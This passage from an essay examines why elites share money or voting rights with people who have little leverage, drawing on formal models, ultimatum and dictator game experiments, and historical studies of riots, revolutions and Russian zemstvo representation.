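People whom nobody can profitably tax or employ may still be able to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this threat to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy. If the elite offers nothing, the poor will revolt when

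μY ÷ λ > y,

where Y is average income, μ is the fraction of the economy that survives a revolt, λ is the poor's share of the population, and y is what a poor person receives now. In calm years μ is zero and revolt is pointless. In a crisis, which comes with probability q each year, μ is high enough to make it worthwhile.

In an illustrative example, national income is 100 a year, and the poor, who are nine-tenths of the population, earn 30 of it. A revolt would destroy half the economy and leave the poor with the remaining 50. The highest tax the elite can collect, shared equally among everyone, would raise the poor's income to 60. During a crisis, the elite can therefore offer the poor more than they would get from a revolt. But once the crisis ends, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor's income will fall back to 30.

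The poor can foresee this. If they value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, the best that transfers can offer them is equivalent to a steady yearly income of

60 − 27(1 − q).

This exceeds 50 only if crises occur in more than about 63 per cent of years. If crises are rarer, the poor will reject a generous transfer and revolt, even though both sides would be better off if the elite could be trusted to keep paying.

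This is the commitment problem, which Olson had also noticed when autocrats promise not to confiscate property, since no judge in the country can overrule them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) traced the survival of many inefficient institutions to this problem in its scientific background to the 2024 economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson. Giving poor people the vote solves the problem by changing who sets next year's tax. In the example, a poor majority would vote itself 60 every year, whether or not it could still revolt.

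In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can threaten the elite all the time may be less likely to get the vote than people who can do so only occasionally. If the threat is constant, the elite has to keep paying, so the poor can believe its promises even without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, created a welfare state without handing over power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

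Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later corrected the original paper's proposition about when elites extend the vote, which had oversimplified the timing. In the example above, with a crisis every other year, people who expected to get the vote in the next crisis would accept a transfer in this one, so the elite would gain by delaying the extension. Transfers alone would still not be enough, because people would accept the delay only if they expected the vote to follow.

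Historians and economists also disagree about how well the model fits the cases that inspired it. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* (Osborne 2024) argues that they misread Grey and made errors in presenting the evidence. *Democracy by Mistake*, a study of all democratizations since 1800, found that theories in which rulers deliberately share power may help explain at most about a third of them.

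In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if the poor can never revolt and do not have the vote, the elite gives them neither money nor the vote. If they already have the vote, they keep it and go on taxing the elite, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. They argue that excluding people is hard once they have voting rights and political parties. But some of that difficulty must come from the trouble that excluded people can cause. Acemoglu and Robinson's account of France also shows that the vote is less secure than in the model. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the following year.

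### Sharing power without a threat

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* divides theories of voting rights into two groups. In one, elites give up money to avoid something worse, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In the other, they widen the vote to obtain public goods they could not get otherwise.

The second kind of theory is more promising for people without leverage. The version in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) does not require the excluded to have any power over the elite. Suppose that everyone has £1 and that only half the population, the elite, can vote. A water system would cost all the money in the country and be worth £3 to each person. One party promises to build it. A rival party can instead promise to take everyone's pound and give slightly more than £3 each to a group of voters who make up almost a third of the population. This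 group is nearly two-thirds of the electorate, so the rival wins. Nobody gets clean water, and the other voters lose their pound.

If everyone can vote, the same money buys the support of less than a third of the electorate, which is not enough to win, so both parties promise the water system. Every member of the elite gets something worth £3, including those who would have got nothing when politicians were buying votes. The elite gains by giving the vote to people who could not have forced it to do so.

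Lizzeri and Persico believe that something like this happened in nineteenth-century Britain, although they accept that the threat of revolt may also have mattered. Cities had outgrown their drains, and in the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, filtered water and paved roads. Welfare spending fell from a peak of 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century, which is surprising if the elite extended the vote in 1832 mainly to promise money to the poor.

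The argument works only if the elite wants something that it has to share. Lizzeri and Persico prove that if politics consists only of dividing up money, every member of the elite will oppose giving the vote to anyone else, because new voters will take a share. Even when there is a valuable public good, the elite may lose more than it gains if there are too many new voters. Sewers were worth sharing because, as the statistician William Farr wrote in 1838, epidemics that began in the east end of London travelled west. The poor had a kind of involuntary leverage because, like Carlyle's widow, they could infect the rich. An elite that could buy clean water and medical protection for itself alone would have less reason to reform politics for everyone.

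Leaders also differ in how many supporters they need. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish the selectorate, the people with a formal say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. A dictator who has £1 million to spend and needs the support of ten generals can give each £100,000. A leader with the same budget who needs a million voters can give them only £1 each, and will usually do better by spending the money on a road or a clinic that many people can use.

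A small coalition inside a large selectorate is especially loyal because the leader can easily replace anyone who asks for too much. People outside the selectorate get only the public goods that the leader provides for others and cannot exclude them from. The theory is as harsh as Olson's, but for a different reason. Even a highly productive population could receive little if the leader could stay in power without its support.

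Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add the possibility of revolt. A leader facing revolt can appease people with more public goods, or suppress the freedoms of assembly and information that help them organise. The choice depends partly on the government's sources of revenue, because suppression damages the economy, which hurts a ruler who taxes people's work much more than one who relies on oil revenue. A ruler who stops needing people's taxes therefore has less to lose by making revolt impossible, so people can lose the leverage of both taxation and revolt at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

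### Why generosity under threat does not reveal duty

None of these elites feels any duty to share. It is easy to add one, and doing so shows why past generosity says so little about whether the duty is there. As an illustration, suppose that an elite has an income of 100 and chooses a transfer, T, to people below it. It maximises

(1 − a) ln(100 − T) + a ln T,

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much it cares about giving compared with keeping. The logarithms (ln) mean that each extra pound matters less to whoever already has more. The elite gives until another pound given is worth exactly as much to it as another pound kept:

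a ÷ T = (1 − a) ÷ (100 − T), so T = 100a.

Without a threat of revolt, an elite with a = 0.1 gives 10, while an elite with a = 0 cares only about what it keeps and gives nothing. If the people below will revolt unless they receive 30, and either elite would rather pay than face a revolt, both give 30.

| Weight on giving (a) | Transfer under threat | Transfer without threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
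| 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 |

An observer who sees a transfer of 30 under this threat learns only that a is no greater than 0.3, so the elite may be completely selfish or fairly generous. The observer can't tell which from the elite's speeches, because a selfish elite also wants people to think it gives from duty. If the threat disappears, the selfish elite stops giving and the mildly dutiful one cuts its gift by two-thirds. In both cases, people who took the 30 as a measure of the elite's conscience would have expected far too much.

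An elite with a = 0.4 can reveal its sense of duty even under threat, because it gives more than it has to. In practice this is hard to detect, since an observer would have to know how much was needed to prevent a revolt. Elites themselves often have to guess that amount, and a selfish elite might give 40 to be safe.

The example also favours the dutiful elite by assuming that its duty never weakens and that its gift always rises in proportion to its income. The second assumption matters for the claim that a very rich elite need share only a little. A real elite might decide that it owed people a fixed minimum, or that it owed them less once they stopped working.

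### What the models leave out

Religion is one missing motive. A donor who gives to save his soul, as some did in Amsterdam, acts as though a were greater than zero, at least while he believes that this kind of giving will help save it.

Members of an elite may also care what their peers think. Suppose the neighbours of the landowner with a = 0 would shun him if he gave less than 5, and he would pay that much to keep their company. He gives 5 even if there is no threat from below. His neighbours' willingness to shun him would then protect his former labourers, even if he felt no duty to them. But if the neighbours also want to save money, they may all accept 2 as enough.

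Some economists have begun to include moral motives in formal models, though not always those of the elite. In *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado 2025), citizens decide how much income to declare for tax partly by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They declare more when the government spends the money on valuable public goods, so a selfish elite has a reason to provide them. Citizens have some influence over the elite because of their moral motives, but only while they have income to declare.

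Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that elites gave poor men the vote mainly because elite values had changed. They point out that the ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before elites in Germany and Sweden gave up power. They accept changed values as the main explanation for British women, who won the vote in two stages, in 1918 and 1928. The suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think the movement seriously threatened revolution, and they add that giving women the vote did not greatly change how much the rich had to pay the poor. If they are right, changed values were enough to extend political rights when doing so cost the rich little, but this is weaker evidence about what values can do when the cost is high.

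Institutions can also outlast the balance of power that created them. Olson argues that England acquired an independent judiciary and a Bill of Rights after 1688 because no group was strong enough to rule alone, so each wanted protection from the others. Courts that elites set up to restrain one another can later protect people who were too weak to take part in the settlement. This depends on who can use the courts and who will enforce their decisions. Olson still explains the later spread of the vote by bargaining power, arguing that excluded groups won it because existing voters profited from dealing with them and found them costly to suppress.

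## Experiments and surveys on how people with power treat people without it

Experimenters can take away a recipient's power to retaliate and see what people still give. This helps because we can't know what the Berkshire justices would have given in the spring of 1795 if there had been no riots.

### Separating fairness from fear

Most of this evidence comes from the two games that Vanderschraaf combined, the ultimatum game and the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject the proposer's offer and leave both players with nothing, while the recipient in the dictator game cannot reject what is offered.

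People who cared only about money would offer almost nothing in an ultimatum game, where the responder can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. They would give nothing in a dictator game, where the recipient has no say. Most people offer more than that. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers in ultimatum games offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and that responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. In *Dictator games* (2011), Engel combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. Dictators gave away 28 per cent on average, but 36 per cent of them gave nothing.

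A proposer in the ultimatum game may make a good offer because he wants to be fair or because he fears that the responder will refuse a bad one. In the dictator game the recipient cannot refuse, so the difference between the average offers in the two games roughly measures what the veto is worth. On these averages, a recipient without a veto gets about 30% less than one with a veto. The averages come from different experiments with different players, so this figure is approximate.

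Even the dictator game may overstate how generous powerful people are, because rulers and landowners can usually take as well as give. When Zhang and Ortmann re-ran Engel's analysis in 2014, most of it held up, but they found that dictators gave noticeably less if the rules also let them take money from the recipient. Keeping everything is the meanest choice in a game that only allows giving, but a dictator who can also take may feel that he is behaving decently by leaving the other person alone.

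Averages also hide large differences between people. A variant called the delta game shows these differences by gradually weakening the responder's veto. If the responder refuses, both players' shares are multiplied by a number, delta. When delta is 0, this is the ordinary ultimatum game. When delta is 0.9, each player loses only a tenth of his share after a refusal, so the responder can protest but can hardly hurt the proposer. When delta is 1, refusing doesn't change either player's share.

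Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, asked students at Leiden University to choose between ways of sharing points with a stranger. They classed the 89 students who usually chose equal shares as prosocial, and 71 others as self-interested. Each student then offered a responder a share of 100 chips. When the responder had a full veto, prosocial students offered 48 chips and self-interested students offered 46. When the responder had the weak veto, prosocial students still offered 45, but self-interested students offered only 32 and expected the responder to be unhappy with the offer.

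In an earlier experiment, van Dijk and colleagues made each chip worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. Self-interested students offered 58 chips to responders who knew this and 43 to those who did not. Prosocial students offered about the same either way. Not knowing that a deal is bad therefore seems to leave people in much the same position as having no power to do anything about it.

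These students resemble the two elites in the earlier illustration who both transferred 30 under threat, although only one cared about giving. Once the veto is gone, how much the recipient gets depends heavily on which kind of person they face.

In 1998, Güth and van Damme tested whether people with a veto would use it to protect someone without one. In their game, a proposer divided money between himself, a responder who could reject the division, and a third player who could not. They concluded that proposers made generous offers because they feared rejection. Responders rejected low offers to themselves, but not low offers to the powerless player. Sugden's workers punished anyone who refused to help a sick colleague, but they had their own place in a system of mutual aid to protect. The responders had no such reason to use their veto for someone else.

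### Resisting together

People who resist an elite usually have to do it together, and each would prefer that the others make the sacrifice. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, built this problem into an ultimatum game. They put 256 students in Finland into groups of one proposer and three responders, who stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the proposer divided 100 points and had to leave each responder at least 10, so the proposer could keep up to 70. An equal division would have given everyone 25.

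From the third round on, most responders could fight back. Each could put up to 10 points into a common pot, and the more they put in, the more likely the proposer was to lose everything he had kept for himself in that round. The responders lost their contributions either way and never received the proposer's points. In the easy condition, one responder acting alone had a good chance of success. In the hard condition, all three had to put in nearly everything they could. The medium condition fell between these, and the impossible condition had no pot.

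| Resistance | Average offer to the three responders together | Average per responder | What proposers thought it fair to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 51.2 | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| Hard | 52.4 | 17.5 | 37.8 |
| Medium | 62.6 | 20.9 | 30.0 |
| Easy | 65.8 | 21.9 | 29.7 |

The totals understate the effect, because 30 points of every offer were compulsory. Of the 70 points they were free to keep, proposers gave up 30 per cent when resistance was impossible, close to the average gift in dictator games, and 51 per cent when it was easy. Responders who could resist only with great difficulty received almost no more than those who could not resist at all. In Gordon and Puurtinen's pairwise comparisons, only the difference between the easy and impossible conditions was statistically significant.

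In the easy condition, proposers raised their average offer from 56 points in the second round to 67 in the third, when they had learned about the pot but nobody had yet used it to punish them. Their later offers hardly depended on whether responders had just succeeded in taking points from them. Proposers apparently reacted more to the possibility of resistance than to resistance itself, much as the elites do in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

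The size of the effect is less certain. In the second round, before anybody knew about the pot, proposers in the easy condition were already offering about 10 points more than those in the impossible condition. Gordon and Puurtinen found that this early difference could easily be due to chance, but it is about two-thirds as large as the later gap of 14.6 points. The easy groups may have included more generous people. If so, the threat of resistance had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

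The proposers' ideas of fairness also seem to have varied with the threat. After the game, those who had faced no resistance said that it would be fair to keep 45 points, while those who had faced easy resistance said 30, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Players also agreed more strongly that it was their role to ensure fairness when resistance was easy than when it was hard. Gordon and Puurtinen comment that proposers' position came to be seen as one of "Noblesse Oblige" when unfairness was risky. If they are right, some of the sense of duty that people hope will replace leverage may come from leverage.

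### When recipients have no power at all

*Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues, 2008) used a modified ultimatum game to vary how much power recipients had. Proposers offered less as recipients became weaker, but offered more again when recipients had no power at all. Proposers apparently treated the game as a negotiation when recipients were weak, and used their advantage, but felt responsible for recipients who were helpless.

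This is the best experimental support for the idea that helplessness can protect people by evoking a sense of duty. It fits Goodin's view that a person's dependence strengthens her claim. The recipients did not expect this protection. They preferred more power to less, and especially wanted to avoid having none. They were too pessimistic in this game, but their preference was reasonable, because a recipient with no power has no protection against a proposer who feels no responsibility.

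In Gordon and Puurtinen's game, completely powerless responders received no more than those with very little power, possibly because there were three responders. Keeping half the money is an equal split in a two-person game, but in a group of four it leaves the proposer with about three times as much as anyone else. Gordon and Puurtinen point out that proposers who faced little or no threat still gave away about half, although three people had to split it.

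Repetition is a less convincing explanation. The proposers who faced no resistance offered only 46 points in their first decision, and their offers did not fall over the 20 rounds, as they would have if generosity had worn off.

The way the two experiments presented the situation may matter more. Gordon and Puurtinen's proposers in the impossible condition never heard that responders in other groups could resist, so nothing drew their attention to how helpless their own responders were. The guaranteed 10 points may also have made the responders seem already provided for. An experiment could test these explanations by varying the number of powerless recipients and telling only some proposers that responders in other groups could resist.

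Dictators also give more when they know something about the recipient. When Bohnet and Frey let dictators identify the recipients and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52 per cent, and about 40 per cent of dictators gave away more than half. When Charness and Gneezy told dictators the recipient's family name, gifts rose from 18 to 27 per cent, but the same information had no effect on offers in ultimatum games. Being known seems to help recipients most when they cannot reject the offer. Mencius made a similar point when he told the king that seeing the ox had made him pity it, but most members of an elite will never meet the people whose lives depend on them.

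### Whether power changes what people value

People who give less to weaker recipients may care less about them, or may care just as much but have less to fear. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) tried to tell these explanations apart in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*. Pairs of students in Zurich had to divide 300 simple sums between them, or 600 if the responder refused the proposed split. The experimenters varied how much of the extra work each player would have to do, and so who had more to lose from a refusal.

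Proposers offered to do less of the work when the responder was in the weak position than when the two were evenly matched. They also offered to do less when they were in the weak position themselves, so the offers did not simply follow the balance of power. After the game, participants could give part of their 17 Swiss franc payment to the Red Cross. Their donations did not differ measurably according to how much power they had held. Ciampaglia and colleagues concluded that power changes how people bargain but may leave their concern for others unchanged.

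Even if that is right, a stable concern for others may still be weak. About two-thirds of the students gave nothing to the Red Cross, which helps people who had no leverage over them, though the students had just done tedious work for the money. Only 98 pairs finished the game, so a modest effect of power could have gone undetected.

Researchers at Maastricht University found that power changed what people considered fair. In their online ultimatum games, pairs of British participants bargained over 100 units. If they failed to agree, either both got 35 or one got 60 and the other 10, and both players knew these amounts in advance. Proposers who could fall back on 60 kept more for themselves than evenly matched proposers did, and thought it fair to do so. Comparing these games with a version in which a computer made the participants' decisions suggested that powerful players had adjusted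 their idea of fairness to fit what they had done.

The weaker players did not usually persuade themselves that they deserved less. But when players had earned their fallback payments in an earlier task, responders who had performed badly lowered their view of a fair share. So if an elite believes it has earned its position, some of the people below it may agree.

Other experiments have looked at whether power makes people less attentive to others. In one, researchers prompted some people to feel powerful, then asked them to draw a letter E on their own foreheads. They were more likely than other participants to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. PsyPost's *Powerful people are quick to notice injustice when they are the victim* describes research in which people who felt powerful were slower to notice unfairness when somebody else suffered from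 it. A landowner may neglect his former labourers without deciding to, because he does not notice what has happened to them.

Bendahan and colleagues (2015) studied leaders who set their own pay and their followers' pay. Leaders who had more followers, or more freedom in setting pay, more often enriched themselves in ways that made the group as a whole worse off. Participants who had tested as more honest behaved better at first, but power affected them too as the game went on.

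The number of people affected may be especially important. In *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses* (2022), Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel gave one participant the chance to take money that a large group of others had earned. Most took as much as they could, and almost everyone took something. Yet the same people were about as generous as participants usually are in ordinary two-person games. This is a serious problem for predicting a ruling class's behaviour from such games, because elites affect most people through taxes, prices and laws, which apply to thousands or millions at once.

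Some people respond to power by feeling more responsible. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which people who generally cared about others acted more responsibly when they were given power. In the paper's first experiment, 76 students wrote about something good that had happened either to themselves or to somebody else. They then imagined organising a sports event and making decisions that affected the athletes. Those who had written about somebody else rated their sense of responsibility at 7.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those who had written about themselves.

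In a second experiment, students imagined being a manager or an assistant. Managers felt clearly more responsible than assistants if they had first written about another person, but not if they had written about themselves. The effect of such a small exercise is encouraging, but Scholl and colleagues measured what people said they felt in an imaginary job, and nobody had to give anything up. The effect of a few minutes of writing could also disappear quickly.

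### Millionaires and future judges

Students who receive power for an hour may behave differently from people who have held it for years. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) therefore recruited people with more than a million euros. According to *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, each millionaire received €100 and chose how much to share with another person, who was either also a millionaire or earned less than €12,500 a year.

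Millionaires in an experiment gave low-income recipients 71 per cent of the money on average, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors likely to give less if they stand to benefit*. Nearly 46 per cent of the millionaires gave everything, compared with about 5 per cent of people in the same role in earlier experiments. When the recipient could reject the offer, the millionaires offered less, about 64 per cent.

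Fear of rejection would have had the opposite effect. Gneezy's explanation is that the millionaires saw the first game as an occasion for generosity and the second as an exchange. As in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiment, recipients did better with no power than with some, although here the power was a full veto and having it left them only about €7 worse off.

This is the clearest sign of noblesse oblige in the experimental literature, but the duty was very cheap to fulfil. The researchers supplied the money, and €71 is less than a hundredth of one per cent of a million euros. For somebody earning €12,500 a year, it is about two days' income. Even a weak sense of duty could be enough to make someone give up so little to help another person so much. The result doesn't show what the same people would do if helping the poor meant selling a house or accepting a much higher tax bill.

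The millionaires may also have been doing what they thought people expected of them. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* asked 837 Americans what they thought the millionaires had given or ought to give. Such an expectation can protect poor people if it covers what they need. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes experiments by Tutic and colleagues in which better-off people gave more money than others but less time. A norm that the rich should share their money may not make them generous in other ways.

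Wealth also has no consistent effect on generosity in the wider population. Côté, House and Willer reported in 2015 that higher-income Americans were less generous than poorer Americans only in states with high inequality. Later analyses of large samples from the United States, Germany and 30 countries found no such pattern.

Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits studied people who were likely to hold power in future. *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that they tested 208 Yale Law School students in 2007, 2010 and 2013. The students played a dictator game in which the cost of giving varied. If a student has $10 and the recipient gets 50 cents for each dollar the student gives up, a student who wants them to end up equal will give up $6.67, and one who wants the largest combined total will give up nothing. If the recipient gets $2 for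 each dollar, the first student will give up $3.33 and the second will give up all $10.

Students at Yale favoured the larger total over equality by about four to one, according to Boston University. Berkeley undergraduates did so by about three to two, and American adults in general split about evenly. *Study suggests elite in US favor efficiency over equality* (2015) adds that the Yale students were much more likely to be purely selfish.

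An elite that cares about total benefit can still be very generous where help is cheap, as with vaccines for poor children. But people who need a lot of help and will never be able to produce much in return would fare badly under such an elite. Justice as mutual advantage leaves out the same people.

Some of these values can be taught. Yale assigns first-term law students to instructors at random, so Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009), in *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, could compare otherwise similar students who had different teachers. Students whose instructors stressed traditional economic ideas put more weight on total payoffs relative to equality than students whose instructors drew on the humanities. If one term of teaching can make future judges and officials care less about equality, different teaching might make them care more, though elites usually choose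 how to educate their own children.

In *Wealthy Americans and Redistribution*, Cohn and colleagues compared the fairness preferences of rich Americans with those of everyone else. The rich accepted more inequality and wanted less redistribution. The difference came mainly from people who became rich during their own lives, and less from those born rich. This fits the old idea that inherited privilege carries obligations, and suggests that people who feel they earned their fortunes may be less inclined to share them.

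### Small stakes and fixed rules

Few experiments on power involve people who have much of it. *Rival or comrade?* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects the way people treat others. In 82 per cent of them, researchers created the power, for instance by assigning roles or asking people to recall a time when they felt powerful. Fewer than 17 per cent measured power that people already held, and some of those only asked people how powerful they felt.

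The sums are also small. Gordon and Puurtinen's students received about €14 each, and in *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, the players' "wealth" ranged from 19 cents to $3. Participants usually receive the money as a gift, whereas most rich people do not think of their fortunes as luck. This matters because people share a windfall more readily than money they feel they have earned. In *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, dictators who had doubled their money by luck gave away about 37 per cent of it, compared with 27 per cent for those whose money had not changed.

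Participants also know that a researcher will see what they do. When experimenters ran the dictator game so that even they could not tell what each person gave, gifts fell by about half. Public figures have an audience too, which may make them more generous when they give openly. That audience will do less to restrain them in decisions that the public never hears about or whose victims few people notice.

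In most of these games, the experimenter decides how much power each player has. Gordon and Puurtinen's proposers could respond to the threat of resistance only by offering more, while a real elite can also ban unions, arrest organisers or make voting difficult. Gordon and Puurtinen note that legal and physical obstacles to collective action allow the powerful to keep their freedom without worrying about what those below them think. The experiments therefore measure how elites might treat people with a given amount of leverage, not whether elites would let them keep it.

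A single decision is also weak evidence of protection that has to last for generations. Suppose a family without leverage depends entirely on one landowner, then on his heir, and then on the heir's heir. If each were as likely to give something as the people in Engel's dictator games, and their choices were unrelated, the chance that all three would give would be 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 26 per cent. Heirs learn from their parents, however, so the chance could be much higher in a landowning family with a strong tradition of duty and much lower in one with a tradition of meanness.

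The odds improve greatly if the family can turn to many independent givers. With ten, at least one would almost certainly give something, though perhaps not enough to live on. This advantage shrinks if the wealthy copy one another or if a few of them come to own nearly everything.

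## Statistical evidence from revolts, mass armies and oil wealth

Researchers cannot experimentally change a government's oil wealth or its need for soldiers. To learn how elites behave when the stakes are high, they study events that changed people's leverage for reasons unrelated to the elite's generosity. If sharing depends on leverage, elites should share more when a revolt looks likely or when they need a large army, and less when their income stops depending on what people produce.

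### Riots and the vote in England

The Captain Swing riots, in which farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines, began in the Kent village of Sevenoaks on 3 August 1830 and peaked that November. The following March, a bill to widen the right to vote passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Prime Minister Earl Grey obtained a new election, which amounted to a referendum on the bill. Whigs and Radicals supported reform, and most Tories opposed it.

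Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), used this timing to test whether the riots changed how people voted. They counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for how each constituency had voted before. Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of about 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. Across England, that share rose on average from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. The average constituency had nine riots nearby, so by this estimate, the riots account for four or five points of the roughly 14-point rise, somewhat less than the half that Aidt and Franck claim.

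Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. Aidt and Franck therefore matched constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, and found that reformers did about 14 points better in the first group. They also used distance from Sevenoaks, because the riots spread from there along the main roads as labourers heard about them from travellers. The reformers' share fell by 2.6 points with each extra day's walk from the village. Sevenoaks is close to London, which could have influenced opinion in other ways, but the pattern remained after they allowed for each constituency's links to the capital. Estimates based on this distance are large enough to explain the reformers' entire gain.

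The result is more convincing because the riots did not predict how constituencies had voted in 1830, before most of the unrest, and because riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect.

Voters who lived near the riots may have pitied the labourers as well as feared them. But the reform they supported did not give farm labourers the vote. The 1832 act gave it to householders with property worth at least £10 a year in the towns and to larger tenants in the counties. The electorate grew from 2 or 3 per cent of the population to between 4 and 6 per cent. The Whig leaders had long wanted to enfranchise "respectable" property owners, whom they expected to support them.

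The same government sent troops against the rioters, and the courts had nineteen of them hanged and nearly 500 transported to Australia. The elite did share power in response to the labourers' threat, but with people who already had property.

### Revolutions in other countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked for the same effect across Europe between 1820 and 1938. The threat of revolution is hard to measure, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, reasoning that an uprising in Paris would encourage radicals in Brussels and worry the government there. One more event was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 per cent higher odds of a major voting reform. If the chance of reform in a given year was 5 per cent, that would raise it to about 8 per cent.

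If foreign revolutions could have led to reform only by frightening elites, this shows that fear caused reform. But revolutions also spread ideas, which may have persuaded some members of the elite. Aidt and Jensen allow for income, education, war and the spread of Enlightenment ideas, among other things. They calculate that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa, where riots between 1990 and 2007 were often followed by democratic reforms.

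Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, examined voting rights around the world since the first representative institutions. He concluded that poorer men won the vote by threatening revolution, while women won it mainly because parties competed for their support. On his account, women benefited from a contest among people who already had power. Acemoglu and Robinson instead attributed women's suffrage to changed social values. If their explanation is right, the reform is stronger evidence that conscience can lead elites to extend rights than it would be under Przeworski's.

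Przeworski also disputes their account of Germany, where they thought the elite had bought workers off instead of giving them power. He points out that Germany introduced a broad male vote when it unified in 1871. He also cites the economic historian Peter Lindert, who found that the social insurance created by Chancellor Otto von Bismarck redistributed very little.

### When unrest brought less representation

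Tsar Alexander II feared a peasant revolt and argued in 1856 that the state should abolish serfdom before the peasants did so themselves. He freed the serfs in 1861. Three years later he created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed the number of seats for landowners, townspeople and peasants in each district. Peasants held about 41 per cent of the seats on average, but had a majority in only eight of 365 districts.

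In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) asked whether peasants got more assembly seats in districts where they had caused more unrest. The seats were valuable to peasants, since Steven Nafziger, one of the four researchers, had found that assemblies with more peasants spent more on public services and taxed the nobility more heavily. The researchers measured unrest as the share of years between 1851 and 1863 in which a Soviet-era chronicle recorded a disturbance in the district. Some disturbances were small, but in the spring of 1861 more than 17,000 peasants demonstrated in Perm province, and soldiers shot some of them.

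Peasants got fewer seats in districts with more unrest. Dower and colleagues compared a district at the 25th percentile of unrest with one at the 75th. In a plain comparison, the peasants' share of seats differed by about one percentage point. But the chronicle missed many disturbances, which would hide part of the effect, so they also predicted unrest from how common serfdom had been in each district. By this method, the peasants' share was 48.3 per cent in the calmer district and 38.5 per cent in the more restless one. A third estimate, which used religious divisions to predict unrest, was similar but less precise.

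The true effect may be smaller than ten points. The larger estimate assumes that serfdom affected the number of seats only by making peasants restless. Seats depended partly on property, and serfs had lived on private estates, so some of the difference could reflect the wealth of local landowners. But Dower and colleagues got similar results after allowing for soil, population and the amount of land the law allotted to former serfs.

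Individual districts show the same pattern. In Solikamsk, a district of Perm province with a history of mass protest, officials gave landed nobles more assembly seats than there were nobles to fill them. In two quiet districts of Kazan province with similar numbers of nobles, officials let peasants dominate the assemblies.

Most theories of reform predict the opposite, that people who can organise a revolt more easily will win more power. Acemoglu and Robinson's model is an exception, because it allows an elite to buy off people who pose a constant threat without giving them a say. The Russian seats fit that model.

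Dower and colleagues then tested the reasoning behind the prediction. If officials withheld seats because they could buy peasants off, restless peasants should have received more money instead, especially in districts that had no zemstvo. The researchers used the growth in rural schools between 1860 and 1880 as a measure of spending on peasants. Among districts without a zemstvo, those with more unrest gained fewer new schools, so restless peasants did not get more spending in place of seats.

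Dower and colleagues think officials probably feared that seats would help rebellious peasants to organise. They also suggest that the government gave landowners more power in restless districts to get them to keep order, because the treasury usually paid for the troops.

Aidt and Jensen's model shows when a threat will fail. An elite that expects a revolt prefers extending the vote to repression if

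cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy ÷ (1 − β),

where β is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. If democracy would cost the elite 5 a year and β is 0.9, the elite will use force whenever force costs less than 50. People can therefore lose leverage without becoming any less angry or less organised, if repression becomes cheaper.

### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

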